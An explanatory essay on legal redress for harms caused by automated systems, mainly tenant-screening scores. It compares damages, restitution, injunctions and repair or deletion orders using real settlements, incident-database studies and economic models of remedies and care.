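# Redress for AI harms: compensating victims and correcting the system

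## Compensation and correction: what each remedy does after an AI harm

Redress for AI harms is the area of law that applies after an automated system has injured people or wrongly excluded them from something. A court or regulator can order a compensatory remedy, a corrective remedy or both. A *compensatory remedy* gives victims money or another benefit to make up for their loss. A *corrective remedy* is a binding duty to change, restrict, retrain or delete a model, its data or the way people use it.

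Suppose a software company trains a model that scores rental applicants from 0 to 100, and sells the scores to several hundred landlords, who decline anyone below 60. The model marks applicants down heavily if an earlier landlord filed to evict them, even if the court dismissed the case. Over two years, landlords wrongly reject 6,000 people because of their scores. One of them sues the company, proves that the rejection cost her $4,000 in higher rent and extra application fees, and collects the money. The next morning, another applicant with a dismissed eviction case gets the same low score because the model hasn't changed. The company might fix the model rather than risk paying the other 5,999 people, but the judgment doesn't require it to.

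The woman who won her $4,000 could also be screened by the same model when she applies to another landlord. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of repetition in hiring, which works much like tenant screening. The study covered 4 million job applications from 3 million people, all screened by a single vendor's algorithms. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% were recommended for rejection from all ten, more than chance would produce. The algorithms always return the same output for the same input, so the researchers could also compute how applicants would have fared at positions they never applied for.

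Brownsword and DiMatteo (2025), in *Law of Private Remedies in the Governance of AI*, trace the difficulty to a view of private law in which an individual claimant sues and receives money. But one use of AI can affect many people at once, and money does not remedy every wrong.

Mary Louis, a security guard in Massachusetts, applied for an apartment in 2021 with a housing voucher and a reference from her landlord of 17 years. According to The Guardian's *She didn't get an apartment because of an AI-generated score* (2024), a tenant-screening product called SafeRent gave her a score of 324 when she needed 443, and she had no way to appeal. She became a lead plaintiff for more than 400 Black and Hispanic voucher holders. SafeRent admitted no wrongdoing, but in 2024 it settled for $2.3 million and agreed that for five years it would not score voucher holders or recommend whether to accept them.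 The money compensates for past rejections, and the five-year restriction protects people who had not yet applied. The newspaper noted that settlements rarely change a technology company's core product and that most end with a payment.

### Who receives what

| Remedy | What it requires | Who benefits | Looks back or forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation (damages) | The wrongdoer pays for the victim's loss | The victim, who gets money | Back |
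| Restitution of gains (disgorgement) | The wrongdoer gives up what it earned from the wrong, whatever the victim lost | Usually the victim, sometimes a public fund | Back |
| Fine or civil penalty | The wrongdoer pays a sum meant to punish and deter | The state or a public fund | Back, at the breach |
| Injunction | A judge orders someone to do something or stop doing it, with punishment for contempt of court if they disobey | The claimant, and often other people whom the conduct would have harmed | Forward |
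| Structural injunction | A judge orders an organisation to reform how it works and supervises the reform over time | Everyone who will deal with the organisation | Forward |
| Consent decree | The parties agree on terms and a judge enters them as a court order, so that breach is contempt | Whoever the terms name | Either or both |
| Recall | Product-safety law obliges a company to repair, replace or withdraw a product already in use, including by software update | Current users and the people around them | Forward |

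Compensation and restitution can produce very different sums. RealPage, a Texas property-technology company, has advertised that its AI screening model saves landlords an average of $31 per apartment per year, according to ProPublica's *How Your Shadow Credit Score Could Decide Whether You Get an Apartment*. If the landlord in the invented case gained about that much from the faulty score, restitution would cover very little of the tenant's $4,000 loss. A developer that sells to hundreds of landlords may instead have made profits larger than any loss a single claimant can prove. *Remedies for Robots* (Lemley and Casey, 2019) explains that the law sometimes takes such gains, even when the claimant ends up with a windfall, because it seems unfair to let the wrongdoer keep them.

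The last column of the table describes what each remedy responds to, but a payment for past harm can also influence future behaviour. Lemley and Casey count punitive damages and disgorgement among the tools for changing behaviour. They also argue that "addressing payments for injury solves only part of the problem", since courts often want to prevent the injury. That preference reflects an old question in legal theory about whether a harmful activity may continue for a price (a *liability rule*) or only with the victim's consent (a *property rule*).

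"Recall" has a narrower meaning in the EU's AI Act than in the table. The definition in the European Commission's *Article 3* covers measures to return an AI system to its provider, take it out of service or disable its use. Switching off the tenant score at every landlord's office would be a recall in that sense. The definition doesn't cover repairs, such as an update that corrects the score while it stays in use.

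A single order can combine these remedies. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) settled with the credit-reporting company TransUnion and its tenant-screening subsidiary. The agencies had accused the subsidiary of, among other things, reporting eviction filings without reporting that courts had dismissed them. The companies had to pay $11 million to compensate consumers and a $4 million civil penalty, which went to a CFPB fund. They also had to set up procedures to keep bad eviction records out of future reports. These terms are in the US District Court for the District of Colorado's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction*. The order is a consent decree, meaning that the parties wrote the terms and the judge's signature gave them the force of law. The judge entered it on 18 October 2023, according to the CFPB's *TransUnion Rental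 Screening Solutions, Inc. and Trans Union LLC* case page. The page also lists losses that compensation in such a case might have to cover: longer housing searches, extra application fees, time and money spent correcting errors, higher rent, temporary housing and the loss of the home itself.

### The parts of a tenant-scoring system

An order to "fix the AI" is hard to obey until someone says which part. A drastically simplified version of the invented model fits on one line:

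score = 80 − 25 × (eviction filings) − 5 × (late payments in the past year)

The *training data* are records of past tenancies: what the landlord knew at the start and how the tenancy turned out. RealPage, for comparison, says it uses 30 million lease outcomes paired with consumer financial data. A training program searches for the numbers that best reproduce those outcomes. These numbers, called parameters, are 80, 25 and 5 here. The parameters and the formula that uses them make up the *trained model*. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) calls the training program the trainer and the program it produces the screener. It also notes, importantly for evidence, that anyone with access to the screener can simulate its decisions for one person or a whole population, which nobody can do with a human letting agent.

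The *surrounding software* fetches court records, matches them to the applicant, counts the filings and passes the count to the model. The *decision threshold* is the score an applicant needs to be approved. An applicant with one dismissed filing and no late payments scores 55, below the threshold of 60, and is rejected.

Changing any of these parts would alter the outcome, but some changes are better than others. If the landlords lower the threshold to 50, the wronged applicant gets in, but so does someone with no eviction filings and five late payments. Both score 55, so any threshold would accept or reject them together. If the surrounding software stops counting dismissed cases, the wronged applicant's score rises to 80 and the late payer's stays at 55.

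Erasing the training data, on the other hand, does not change the score. Once trained, the model no longer uses the old tenancy records. If they are all deleted, the 80, the 25 and the 5 remain, and the next applicant with a dismissed filing still scores 55. In its guidance *How do we ensure individual rights in our AI systems?*, the UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, says that a company that erases someone's training data on request need not erase the models built on it, unless those models contain the data or allow someone to infer them. A support vector machine, for instance, is a type of model that keeps a few of its training examples, so a company may have to retrain or delete it to honour a request.

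Engineers usually can't remove what a trained model learned from one set of records. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) stresses that deleting information from a model is unlike deleting a row from a database. It typically requires training a new model without the unwanted data, which is expensive. The paper mainly concerns generative AI, where even a retrained model may produce outputs that resemble the removed material. When a court should go further and order the model itself destroyed (*model deletion*) is a separate question.

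Different organisations often control different parts. The *developer* builds the model, and the *deployer* uses it on or for other people. In the invented case, the software company is the developer and each landlord is a deployer. In Louis's case, the management company told her that the software had rejected her, but according to SafeRent's report, the management company had set the 443-point threshold. Fortune (2024) reported that SafeRent argued in court it should not be liable for discrimination because it left the final decision to landlords. The judge refused to dismiss the case on that ground.

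One organisation can also hold both roles. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, examined 962 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, and found that the developer and deployer were the same in almost 45% of them. The AI Act calls the developer a "provider". Its definition, as reproduced by the Bundesnetzagentur, a German federal regulator, also covers a company that has a system developed for it and puts it into service under its own name. A large landlord that commissioned its own branded score would therefore be a provider.

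### Correcting one decision and correcting the process

A rejected applicant may be able to get her own decision changed without any change to the model. For fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, the ICO lists rights to obtain human intervention, express a view, contest the decision and get an explanation of its logic. The reviewer must have the authority to change the result and must look at all the relevant data. In the invented case, a competent reviewer would notice the dismissal, override the score of 55 and offer the apartment. But the model would still apply the 25-point deduction to the next applicant, who would also have to appeal and might not know there was anything to appeal.

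Rectification is the right to have inaccurate personal data corrected. If a data supplier has recorded "judgment for the landlord" where the court dismissed the case, the applicant can ask for a correction. Scores are harder to correct. The ICO considers a prediction not to be inaccurate so long as the company presents it as a prediction and not as a statement of fact. So an applicant whose dismissed case appears correctly in the records, and who scores 55 anyway, has nothing to rectify. Correcting the training data at her request would not help much either, because one wrong entry among hundreds of thousands barely changes a model. The same mistake repeated across thousands of entries could change it a good deal, but no single person's request would correct them all.

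The TransUnion order helps individuals correct errors and also changes how reports are produced. The companies must name their data suppliers and give consumers their full file free on request, which helps people who look for mistakes. They must also exclude sealed records, unresolved cases and duplicate entries from reports, which protects people who never learn of a mistake. According to the agencies' complaint, the subsidiary had often listed developments in one eviction case as separate evictions, and moved to change the practice only after it learned of the FTC's investigation. Individual disputes could have removed those duplicates one tenant at a time, but new ones would have kept appearing until the subsidiary changed the practice.

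Appeals can also reveal problems that affect people other than the person who appeals. The ICO gives the example of a model whose designers grouped ages into broad bands, such as 20 to 39. That choice can change predictions substantially, but it may be questioned only when someone challenges a result. Developers and deployers can start to diagnose such problems by counting overturned decisions and looking for what they have in common.

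### What followed 1,060 recorded incidents

The broadest count of how often either kind of remedy occurs comes from Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *What Comes After Harm?*. They used all 1,060 complete entries that the AIAAIC repository, a volunteer-run collection of AI incidents and controversies, had received before December 2024. Three researchers read the entries and identified 671 in which somebody had taken concrete action, such as paying a refund, redesigning a product or opening an investigation that had consequences. From a random 200 of those, they built a list of ten types of action and grouped the types under four goals. They then had GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI language model, search all 1,060 entries and the linked news articles for each type. One incident can count under several goals.

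| Goal | Share of incidents | Actions counted, with their shares |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgment: making the harm visible | 54% | Statements by those responsible (51%), public outcry (9%) |
| Attribution: assigning responsibility | 47% | Investigations (34%), legal action (17%) |
| Remedy: penalties or redress for past harm | 25% | Removal of content or product recall (11%), fines and other sanctions (11%), compensation (6%) |
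| Reform: preventing a repeat | 20% | Design changes (11%), new laws or policies (7%), discontinued products (4%) |

At least 55% of incidents ended with neither Remedy nor Reform, a minimum that assumes no incident received both. Only 65 incidents involved compensation.

The 20% for Reform, the study's measure of systemic change, is higher than the share of cases in which someone ordered a correction. Companies initiated 109 of the 112 design changes and 39 of the 47 discontinuations, mostly at their own discretion and with no outside check on whether the change lasted. Regulators and other government bodies initiated design changes in 0.8% of incidents. Binding corrections are probably somewhat more common than that, because changes that a company accepted under a settlement may be counted as company-initiated, but they are plainly a small minority. Xiao and colleagues also place recalls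 under Remedy, not Reform, whereas this report treats a compulsory recall as a corrective remedy.

The coding is decent but far from exact. Xiao and colleagues checked the language model against human labels on 20 incidents for each type of action. The model was right 87% of the time overall, but only 80% of the time (four errors in 20) for compensation and for design changes. A few misread articles matter when a category has 65 entries. The human coders agreed with one another 93% of the time, but each pair had only five cases in common.

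The repository's omissions are a bigger source of uncertainty. It draws mainly on news and other public sources, so it leans towards famous cases and can miss private complaints and quiet internal fixes. It would probably miss confidential settlements too. Nobody knows whether it understates or overstates how common redress is overall. Unreported payments and repairs make redress look rarer than it is, but press attention may itself push companies to respond, which would make redress look more common than it is for the ordinary victim.

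Richards and colleagues describe similar problems in the AI Incident Database. Journalists favour surprising or controversial harms, the reports are almost all in English, and only a small fraction of press coverage gets submitted. News stories seldom contain enough technical detail to show what went wrong inside the system. When the database's editors tried to collect official responses from developers and deployers, 97% of the 163 reports they tagged failed to meet their own definition of one. In the few genuine responses, developers and deployers promised to learn and improve without explaining what they would change. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2025), which reviews more than 750 entries, treats uncertainty about the cause, severity and extent of harm as unavoidable in such records.

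Tenant screening is close to a worst case for such datasets. A rejected applicant often doesn't know that a model scored her, and a rejection for a low score is not newsworthy. If a reporter did expose the hypothetical company, the repository would record all 6,000 rejections as one incident, and a single $4,000 payment could be enough to mark it as compensated.

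## Deciding whether harm may continue for a price

The tenant-scoring company in the invented case could pay $4,000 to everyone its model harms and keep harming people. Whether the law should allow this is an old question about remedies. Lawyers usually start with an article about pollution, Calabresi and Melamed's *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (1972), which splits the question into two decisions. When two people's interests conflict, a court or legislature first has to decide whose interest prevails, because otherwise the stronger party gets its way. The winner holds an *entitlement*, such as the right to make noise or the right to quiet.

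The second decision is how to protect the entitlement. Under a *property rule*, anyone who wants the entitlement has to buy it from the holder at a price the holder accepts. The state decides who owns it but doesn't set the price. Under a *liability rule*, someone may take or destroy the entitlement without the holder's consent if they pay a price set by a court or agency, even when the holder would have asked for more. Under an *inalienability rule*, the holder can't give up the entitlement even if he wants to.

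One house can fall under all three. A neighbour who wants it must persuade the owner to sell. A government that wants to build a road through it can take it and pay the assessed value. If the owner signs it away while drunk, the sale is void.

### Why let a court set the price?

Calabresi and Melamed use an imaginary tract of land called Guidacres to explain why the law doesn't use only property rules, even though these seem kinder to the holder. Guidacres has 1,000 owners, each with one parcel they value at $8,000. The 100,000 residents of a nearby town want the land for a park, which would be worth $100 to each of them. The land is worth $8 million to its owners and $10 million to the town, so a sale could leave everyone better off.

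But the town needs the whole tract. An owner who guesses that the town would pay up to $10 million has a good reason to refuse $8,000 and wait for a share of the extra $2 million. Economists call such an owner a *holdout*. Even two holdouts can block the purchase. If 998 owners sell for $8,000 and the last two each insist on $1.1 million, the total comes to almost $10.2 million, which is more than the town would pay, so the park isn't built.

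The buyers have a similar problem. A resident who would pay $100 can claim that the park is worth nothing to him and hope that his neighbours cover the cost. If enough residents try to be *free riders* like this, the town can't raise even $8 million.

A liability rule avoids both problems. The government takes the land at an assessed price, taxes the residents to pay for it, and builds the park. But the price is hard to assess. An owner who says his parcel is worth $12,000 to him may be bluffing, or he may value it more because he grew up there. The government can't tell which from the $10,000 his neighbours accepted for identical parcels. Governments usually pay the market value anyway, knowing that it will sometimes be wrong.

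Accidents are an even clearer case for liability rules, because a driver can't negotiate in advance with everyone he might hit for the right to injure them. But a thief knows what he wants and who owns it, so he could have made an offer. Calabresi and Melamed use this difference to explain why the law doesn't simply charge thieves for what they take. A thief's willingness to pay the assessed value doesn't prove that the thing is worth more to him than to its owner. The law therefore adds a punishment, to stop people from turning every property rule into a liability rule whenever it suits them.

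AI developers can be in either position. A tenant-scoring company may know that its model will wrongly reject about 1,000 people next year, but it can't know which 1,000, so it resembles the driver. A company that wants to train a voice generator on one singer's recordings resembles the thief in that it knows whom to ask. The reasoning about Guidacres would favour damages for the tenants and a consent requirement for the singer. If the company wants recordings of ten million people, though, bargaining becomes difficult again.

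### Four rules and a ban

Before 1972, lawyers recognised three ways to settle a dispute between a polluter and a neighbour. The court could forbid the pollution unless the neighbour agreed to it, allow it in return for damages, or allow it outright. The standard example of damages is *Boomer v. Atlantic Cement*, which New York's highest court decided in 1970. People living near a cement works sued over its air pollution. The court found that the pollution was a nuisance, an unlawful interference with their use of their land, but it let the company avoid an injunction by paying permanent damages, a single payment for past and future harm. The court based the amount on how much the continuing pollution lowered the value of the neighbours' land.

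Calabresi and Melamed recommend damages of this kind when bargaining is difficult and nobody is sure whether the polluter or the neighbours could avoid the harm more cheaply. If the factory can pay for all the harm and still make a profit, the pollution is probably worth its cost, and if it can't, it closes. When the court knows who can avoid the harm most cheaply, it doesn't need this test and can give the entitlement to the other side.

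Their framework also revealed a fourth rule, because a polluter's entitlement can have either kind of protection, just as a victim's can. Under this rule, the neighbours can stop the pollution but have to compensate the factory. By coincidence, the Supreme Court of Arizona reached much the same result in the same year, as Krier and Schwab (1995) recount in *Property Rules and Liability Rules*. The developer Del Webb had gradually expanded Sun City, a retirement community, to within 500 feet of some cattle feedlots. The court ordered the feedlots to leave because of the smell and the flies, but it also ordered Del Webb to pay a reasonable amount towards moving or closing them, since Del Webb had brought the residents there.

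The same rules can apply to the tenant score.

| Holder and protection | Polluting factory | Tenant-scoring company |
|---|---|---|
| Victims, property rule | The factory must stop unless the neighbours consent | The company must stop using the score until the people it would harm consent |
| Victims, liability rule | The factory may pollute if it pays damages | The company may keep the score if it pays the people it wrongly rejects |
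| Company, property rule | The factory may pollute, and the neighbours can only pay it to stop | The company may keep the score, and applicants can only pay it to change |
| Company, liability rule | The neighbours may stop the pollution if they cover the factory's assessed loss | Applicants or a public agency may require a correction if they cover its assessed cost |
| Inalienability rule | Nobody may agree to pollution above a fixed limit | Nobody may agree to certain scores, such as one based on medical records |

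A ban until the victims consent would usually be permanent in practice, because most of the people the score will harm haven't applied for an apartment yet and so can't consent. If the company is instead free to continue, the harm could persist even if future applicants would together be willing to pay for a correction, because they can't find one another and each would prefer that somebody else paid.

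Making the victims pay for the correction would be perverse if the company broke the law, but it makes more sense if the company did nothing wrong when it built the system. Suppose the company legally counted dismissed eviction cases for years, until a city decided that nobody should lose a home over one. The city could require the change and pay for it out of taxes. Calabresi and Melamed think political bodies are better suited to this than courts, because a court would struggle to work out how much each person benefited and to collect the money from people who deny benefiting at all. They also point out that the fourth rule can protect people a judge has no wish to hurt. In their example, a factory burns cheap coal and pollutes a wealthy neighbourhood, but it employs low-paid workers and sells mostly to the poor. If the homeowners pay for better coal, the air improves and the workers keep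 their jobs.

The ban on consent needs a stronger justification because it overrides the people it is supposed to protect. One reason for it is harm to third parties. If healthy applicants could volunteer their medical records for a better score, landlords would become suspicious of anyone who refused. Another is that people may want protection from decisions they would make under pressure, such as signing whatever they are given the night before they have to move out. A third is paternalism, the belief that somebody else knows better. Calabresi and Melamed warn that these arguments can disguise a transfer of wealth from one group to another, which is a reason to check who gains from a ban. Healthy tenants might lose a small discount under the ban on volunteering medical records.

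### Where an order to repair fits

An order to repair looks like a property rule because the company can't avoid it by paying a price set by the court, but it forbids only one way of running the system. Krier and Schwab treat the entitlement as all or nothing for simplicity, and note that a real polluter is more likely to have a right to pollute up to some point. Similarly, applicants can have the right not to lose points for a dismissed case while the company keeps the right to score them. The order strongly protects this narrow entitlement, and the company can comply without anyone's permission.

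Suppose a smaller screening company has a system that will earn $10 million over the rest of its life. If the company leaves the system alone, the system will wrongly reject 1,000 more applicants, who will lose $4,000 each, or $4 million altogether. A repair would cost $3 million, prevent all of that harm and leave the earnings unchanged. The table ignores landlords and legal fees.

| Remedy | What the company does | Company keeps | Applicants lose | Combined result |
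|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Leaves the fault in place | $10m | $4m | $6m |
| Damages of $4m | Repairs the system | $7m | $0 | $7m |
| Damages of $2m | Leaves the fault and pays | $8m | $2m | $6m |
| Order to repair | Repairs the system | $7m | $0 | $7m |
| Order to delete, with no deal | Deletes the system | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Accurate damages work as well as the order. The company would owe $4 million in compensation, so it spends $3 million on the repair instead. If the court assesses the damages at $2 million, the company pays them and keeps the fault. Even if the court values each loss perfectly, the total can be this low if half of the 1,000 applicants never discover why they were rejected and the other half collect $4,000 each. The company will make the repair if damages would exceed $3 million, so the total can fall short of the true harm by up to a quarter and still lead to the repair.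 The same arithmetic affects how much care a developer takes before any harm occurs.

Suppose the victims can waive an order in return for money. The company will never pay more for a waiver than it would cost to obey. If a $3 million repair satisfies the order, the victims can get at most $3 million. They would want at least $4 million to put up with the fault, so there is no deal and the company makes the repair.

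An order to delete the system raises the limit to $10 million, the amount the company would lose by obeying. The victims could demand up to two and a half times their actual loss for permission to carry on unrepaired. If they insisted on the repair as well, the company could still pay them up to $7 million. Some people may not mind this, since the company caused the problem, but the deal may fail because everyone has to agree to the waiver. Krier and Schwab observe that holdouts can become a bigger problem as there is more to gain. One applicant who wants $5 million could cause the deletion of a system that would have been worth $7 million after the repair.

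The limit is $10 million only if the company can't replace what it deletes. If it could train a sound new model for $6 million and earn just as much from it, the limit would be $6 million. Whether deletion is ever proportionate is a separate question.

Repair orders can also be a mistake. Suppose the repair costs $5 million and everything else stays the same. If the company owes only damages, it pays the applicants $4 million, keeps $6 million and leaves the fault in place. If a court orders the repair, the company keeps $5 million. The order wastes $1 million because the company spends $5 million to prevent $4 million of harm. A single victim could accept, say, $4.5 million to waive the order, which would leave both sides better off. With 1,000 victims, most of whom don't know that they are victims, this bargain is very unlikely.

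A public agency often holds the right to enforce the order, as the FTC and CFPB did in the TransUnion settlement. Individual applicants then cannot sell the company permission to continue. This prevents them from extracting an excessive payment, but it also rules out a private bargain that could have corrected a mistaken order. The company would have to ask the agency or the judge to change the terms.

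Even so, I would not call the $5 million repair plainly wrong. The calculation gives equal weight to a dollar lost by the company and a dollar lost by a rejected tenant, and a judge may have good reasons not to. Calabresi and Melamed accept the distribution of wealth as a reason for choosing a rule, even if the rule is somewhat less efficient. Spending $1 million so that 1,000 people are not wrongly turned away from housing might be reasonable.

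### What the court knows and what the company knows

Many readers of the 1972 article concluded that courts should use property rules when bargaining is easy and damages when it is hard. Krier and Schwab object that this compares realistic bargaining with an idealised court. They borrow the point from the economist A. Mitchell Polinsky and illustrate it with a polluter who could prevent $120,000 of harm for $100,000. If the court underestimates the harm at $90,000, the polluter pays that amount and keeps polluting.

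If the parties can bargain easily, either an injunction or damages will work, because they can negotiate a different outcome if the court decides badly. If they can't bargain but the court can measure the harm, damages are better. If they can't bargain and the court can't measure the harm, there is no general reason to prefer one remedy to the other. Krier and Schwab think this situation is common, since a large number of victims makes it harder both to bargain and to measure the harm. They also expect damages to be too low, because courts tend to use market prices, which leave out any value a home has to its owner beyond what a buyer would pay.

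They criticize a later attempt to patch the simple lesson. Under the patched rule, judges should use damages if bargaining is hard, but only if they can estimate the harm. Otherwise they should use injunctions, but only if bargaining is easy. The rule gives no answer when bargaining is hard and the harm is uncertain, because each instruction sends the judge back to the other.

Automated systems make part of the court's task easier, because an expert can rerun past applications without the dismissed filings and list the people whose scores would have passed. But the list wouldn't show who would have got an apartment, since a landlord may have preferred somebody else, or how much money would compensate someone for six months in a shelter.

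The economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell gave the best-known defence of damages in 1996. According to the summary in Sherwin (2007), *Property, Rules, and Property Rules*, they argued that when bargaining is impossible, damages based on even a rough estimate of the average harm will usually do better than an injunction or no liability. Their reason is that a company knows things about itself that the court doesn't, such as what a repair would cost. In the example, damages of $4 million lead the company to repair the system if the repair costs $3 million and to leave it as it is if the repair costs $5 million, so the court doesn't need to find out the cost. An order to repair would lead to the same repair even if it cost $9 million.

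Rough estimates of harm can be good enough because the mistakes partly cancel out. Suppose a court can tell only that the harm is either $3 million or $5 million, with equal odds, so it charges the company $4 million. If the company can repair the system for $3.5 million, it will. The repair wastes $500,000 if the harm is $3 million and saves $1.5 million if it is $5 million.

Krier and Schwab, who had seen the argument before publication, were sceptical. Kaplow and Shavell had imagined three equally likely levels of harm, $500, $1,000 and $1,500, and a judge who charges the $1,000 average. Krier and Schwab asked how the judge would learn the three levels, or that they were equally likely. Kaplow and Shavell also limited the argument themselves. They assumed that estimates of harm are not consistently too low, and they found that neither rule is better in every case when bargaining is difficult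 but still possible. They also thought that property rules might be better for stopping people from taking physical things. If the price for taking something is too low, many people may try to take it, and the owner can't pay them all to stay away. A singer whose voice any developer could copy for a small fixed sum would have the same problem.

I think the assumption about low estimates is the main weakness in applying the argument to AI. If most rejected applicants never file a claim because they don't know a model scored them, the company will pay far less than the harm it caused, even if a judge carefully values the few claims that are filed.

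Sherwin explains that a court must put a figure on the victim's loss to award damages, but only has to rank the two sides' interests to apply a property rule, such as a repair order. A judge who can't say whether the harm is $8 million or $20 million can still see that it exceeds a $3 million repair. So an order is the safer choice when the repair clearly costs less than the harm and many victims will never claim. Damages are more attractive when the cost of repair is very uncertain, if the victims can be found and paid. Many cases will fall in between, and there the judge may have to choose the remedy that would do less harm if it turned out to be wrong.

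### Does the choice guide anyone?

I have assumed so far that a company can predict which remedy it will face, but Sherwin doubts this. A remedy can influence a company before anyone sues only if it comes from a rule that covers a whole class of cases, that a court can apply without settling a moral dispute, and that later courts must treat as binding. Such "true property rules" are rare.

American judges usually have discretion over whether to grant an injunction, the most obvious form of property rule. They consider how likely further harm is and whether money would be enough, and they may refuse an injunction that would cause disproportionate hardship. The entitlement itself may be just as vague. If a nuisance is an "unreasonable" interference with someone's land, a factory can't be certain it is committing one until a judge says so. Criminal penalties and the surrender of profits come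 closer to true property rules, but criminal law covers only some wrongs, and courts don't normally make companies give up their profits over injuries from defective products. A company that can't tell whether it faces an injunction or damages doesn't know whether it must stop the harm or how much continuing would cost.

This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes that the choice of remedy will make developers more careful in general, but it matters less once a particular system is in front of a judge. Sherwin accepts that a remedy chosen case by case can affect what happens after the judgment, which may be when most of the harm occurs if a model will score thousands more people. In a car crash, by contrast, the harm is over by the time anyone gets to court. Legislatures could also provide the missing certainty by enacting a true property rule, though a narrow one. For example, a statute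 could require any company whose tenant score counts dismissed cases to remove them within 30 days, with no balancing of hardships and a fine larger than the profit from delay.

### Rights without a price

A different objection is that some wrongs shouldn't have a price at all. If a company rejects people because of their race and pays each of them $4,000, it would be grotesque to say it has bought the right to discriminate, even if everyone agreed the amount was correct.

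Calabresi and Melamed would largely agree. Their framework includes rights that nobody can buy, and it allows compensation when someone violates them. In their example, the law may forbid a person to sell a kidney and still award damages if a driver destroys it. Similarly, a court can order a company to stop discriminating and to pay the people it has already rejected, without implying that the payment bought permission to discriminate.

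Calabresi later argued in *A Broader View of the Cathedral* (Calabresi, 2014) that people had also misunderstood the price under a liability rule, which need not imitate a market price. Courts can set it so high that the entitlement becomes almost inalienable without a formal ban, or so low that it encourages the taking. His example of a low price comes from his own family. When the authorities took his great-uncle's land outside Bologna for an airport, they paid only its value as farmland, although developers would have paid much more. As an example of a high price, he mentions the idea of paying homeowners four times the market value when the government takes their houses for a private development.

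If the screening company had to pay four times the applicants' loss, it would owe $16 million. Since the system earns only $10 million, the company would repair it if it could and otherwise switch it off. I think this only partly answers the objection that paying damages is always cheaper than stopping the harm, because a company with a system that earns $50 million could still decide to pay. If a right is supposed to hold whatever the other side would gain by breaking it, the remedy has to include an order. Calabresi and Melamed themselves admit that explaining entitlements only through efficiency and distribution "does not seem wholly satisfactory".

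### Prohibitions and prices in code

The difference between forbidding something and charging for it also appears in software. Lemley and Casey describe two ways to program a machine to follow a legal rule. One is an if-then statement: if the light is red, do not enter the junction. This works like an injunction. The other is to give running the light a negative weight in the machine's calculation, based on the chance of a fine and the increased risk of a crash. This works like damages, because the car may still run the light if saving time is weighted heavily enough. An infinitely large negative weight would have the same effect as the if-then statement.

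For the tenant score, an if-then rule could exclude any case the court dismissed. Alternatively, the company could train the model with a $4,000 penalty for every wrongful rejection. Training would then balance that penalty against what landlords lose on tenants who don't pay, and the model might still mark down some people with dismissed cases because doing so improved its predictions. A company ordered to stop counting dismissed cases therefore couldn't comply by training the model with a penalty.

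Lemley and Casey nevertheless expect most machines to treat the law as a set of weights. Human drivers understand that a rule against running red lights has unstated exceptions, such as getting out of the way of an oncoming truck. A programmer who writes an absolute rule has to think of every exception beforehand. Absolute rules can also have strange side effects. A car that must never risk hitting a pedestrian might avoid ordinary streets and add to the traffic on the motorway.

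These are good reasons to be careful with absolute rules for cars, but they are weaker for the tenant score. A car has to estimate whether someone is about to step into the road, whereas court records usually show whether an eviction case was dismissed. It is also hard to think of an emergency in which a landlord would need to count a dismissed case.

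## Predicting how a developer will respond to each remedy

A company with a known fault in its system can compare the cost of a repair with the damages it would otherwise pay. Before launch, a company may not know whether a fault exists, whether victims would notice it, or what a court would do if they sued. A remedy that works well for known faults may therefore do very little to make a developer look for undiscovered ones.

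### The economic model of care

Economists treat a precaution as a purchase, which a company makes if the price is lower than the liability it expects to avoid. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, gives a standard version that covers accidents of every kind. The company chooses how much to spend on care so as to make this total as small as possible:

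x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

Here x is the spending on care, and p(x) is the probability of an accident at that level of spending. An accident would do harm h, the chance of a lawsuit afterwards is q, and the company has assets y. The formula uses min(h, y), the smaller of the two, because a company can't pay out more than it has.

Society would do best if the company minimised x + p(x) × h, the cost of care plus the expected harm. Each extra dollar of care lowers the risk by less than the one before, so at some point another dollar would prevent less than a dollar of expected harm. A company that is certain to face a lawsuit and has the money to pay will stop spending at that point. If it might escape a lawsuit (q is less than 1) or can't pay for the full harm (y is less than h), it will stop too early.

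An AI system that does a small harm to many people needs two adjustments. It makes more sense to read q as the share of victims who claim, and to add a factor v for the share of each loss that courts will pay for. A developer then takes a precaution that costs c, and removes a defect that exists with probability p, if

c < p × min(q × v × h, y)

Undetected harm and low claim rates reduce q. If half the victims notice the harm and a fifth of those file a claim, q is 10%. The factor v falls when courts ignore losses that are hard to value. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) mentions that courts sometimes leave out the profits a shop would have made if it hadn't burned down, because the figure is too speculative. Damages for the death of a child also tend to be low, since they depend on earnings many years in the future. Finally, y caps everything else.

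### A defect that may not exist

Suppose a company is about to sell AI software that controls home heating. There is a 50% chance that the software has a defect and will run the boiler when nobody is home. If so, it will waste $200 of gas a year in each of 100,000 homes for two years, until a new product replaces it. That is $20 million a year, or $40 million altogether. A redesign to remove the defect would cost $6 million, before or after launch. Nobody can tell whether the defect exists until the first year's gas bills arrive. Only 10% of the victims claim, but courts award them their full losses, and the company can afford to pay.

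The redesign is worth doing before launch, since it costs $6 million and prevents $20 million of expected harm. But under damages alone, the company would pay only $4 million if the defect existed, so its expected liability is $2 million and it launches without the redesign. If the company then learns of the defect from the claims, repairs would cost $6 million but save only $2 million in second-year claims, so it still won't fix the defect and the harm reaches the full $40 million.

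If a court is also certain to order the company, after the first year, to repair any defect, the harm falls to $20 million. If the defect exists, the company pays $2 million in claims for the first year and $6 million for the repair. The chance of a defect is 50%, so the expected cost of waiting is $4 million. This is still less than the $6 million redesign, so the company launches and waits to see whether the defect exists.

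| Remedy | Developer's expected cost if it waits | Repair before launch? | Harm if the defect exists | Expected harm plus expected repair cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | No | $40m | $20m |
| Damages, 10% of victims claim | $2m | No | $40m | $20m |
| The same damages and a certain repair order after year one | $4m | No | $20m | $13m |
| Damages multiplied by ten | $13m | Yes | $0 | $6m |

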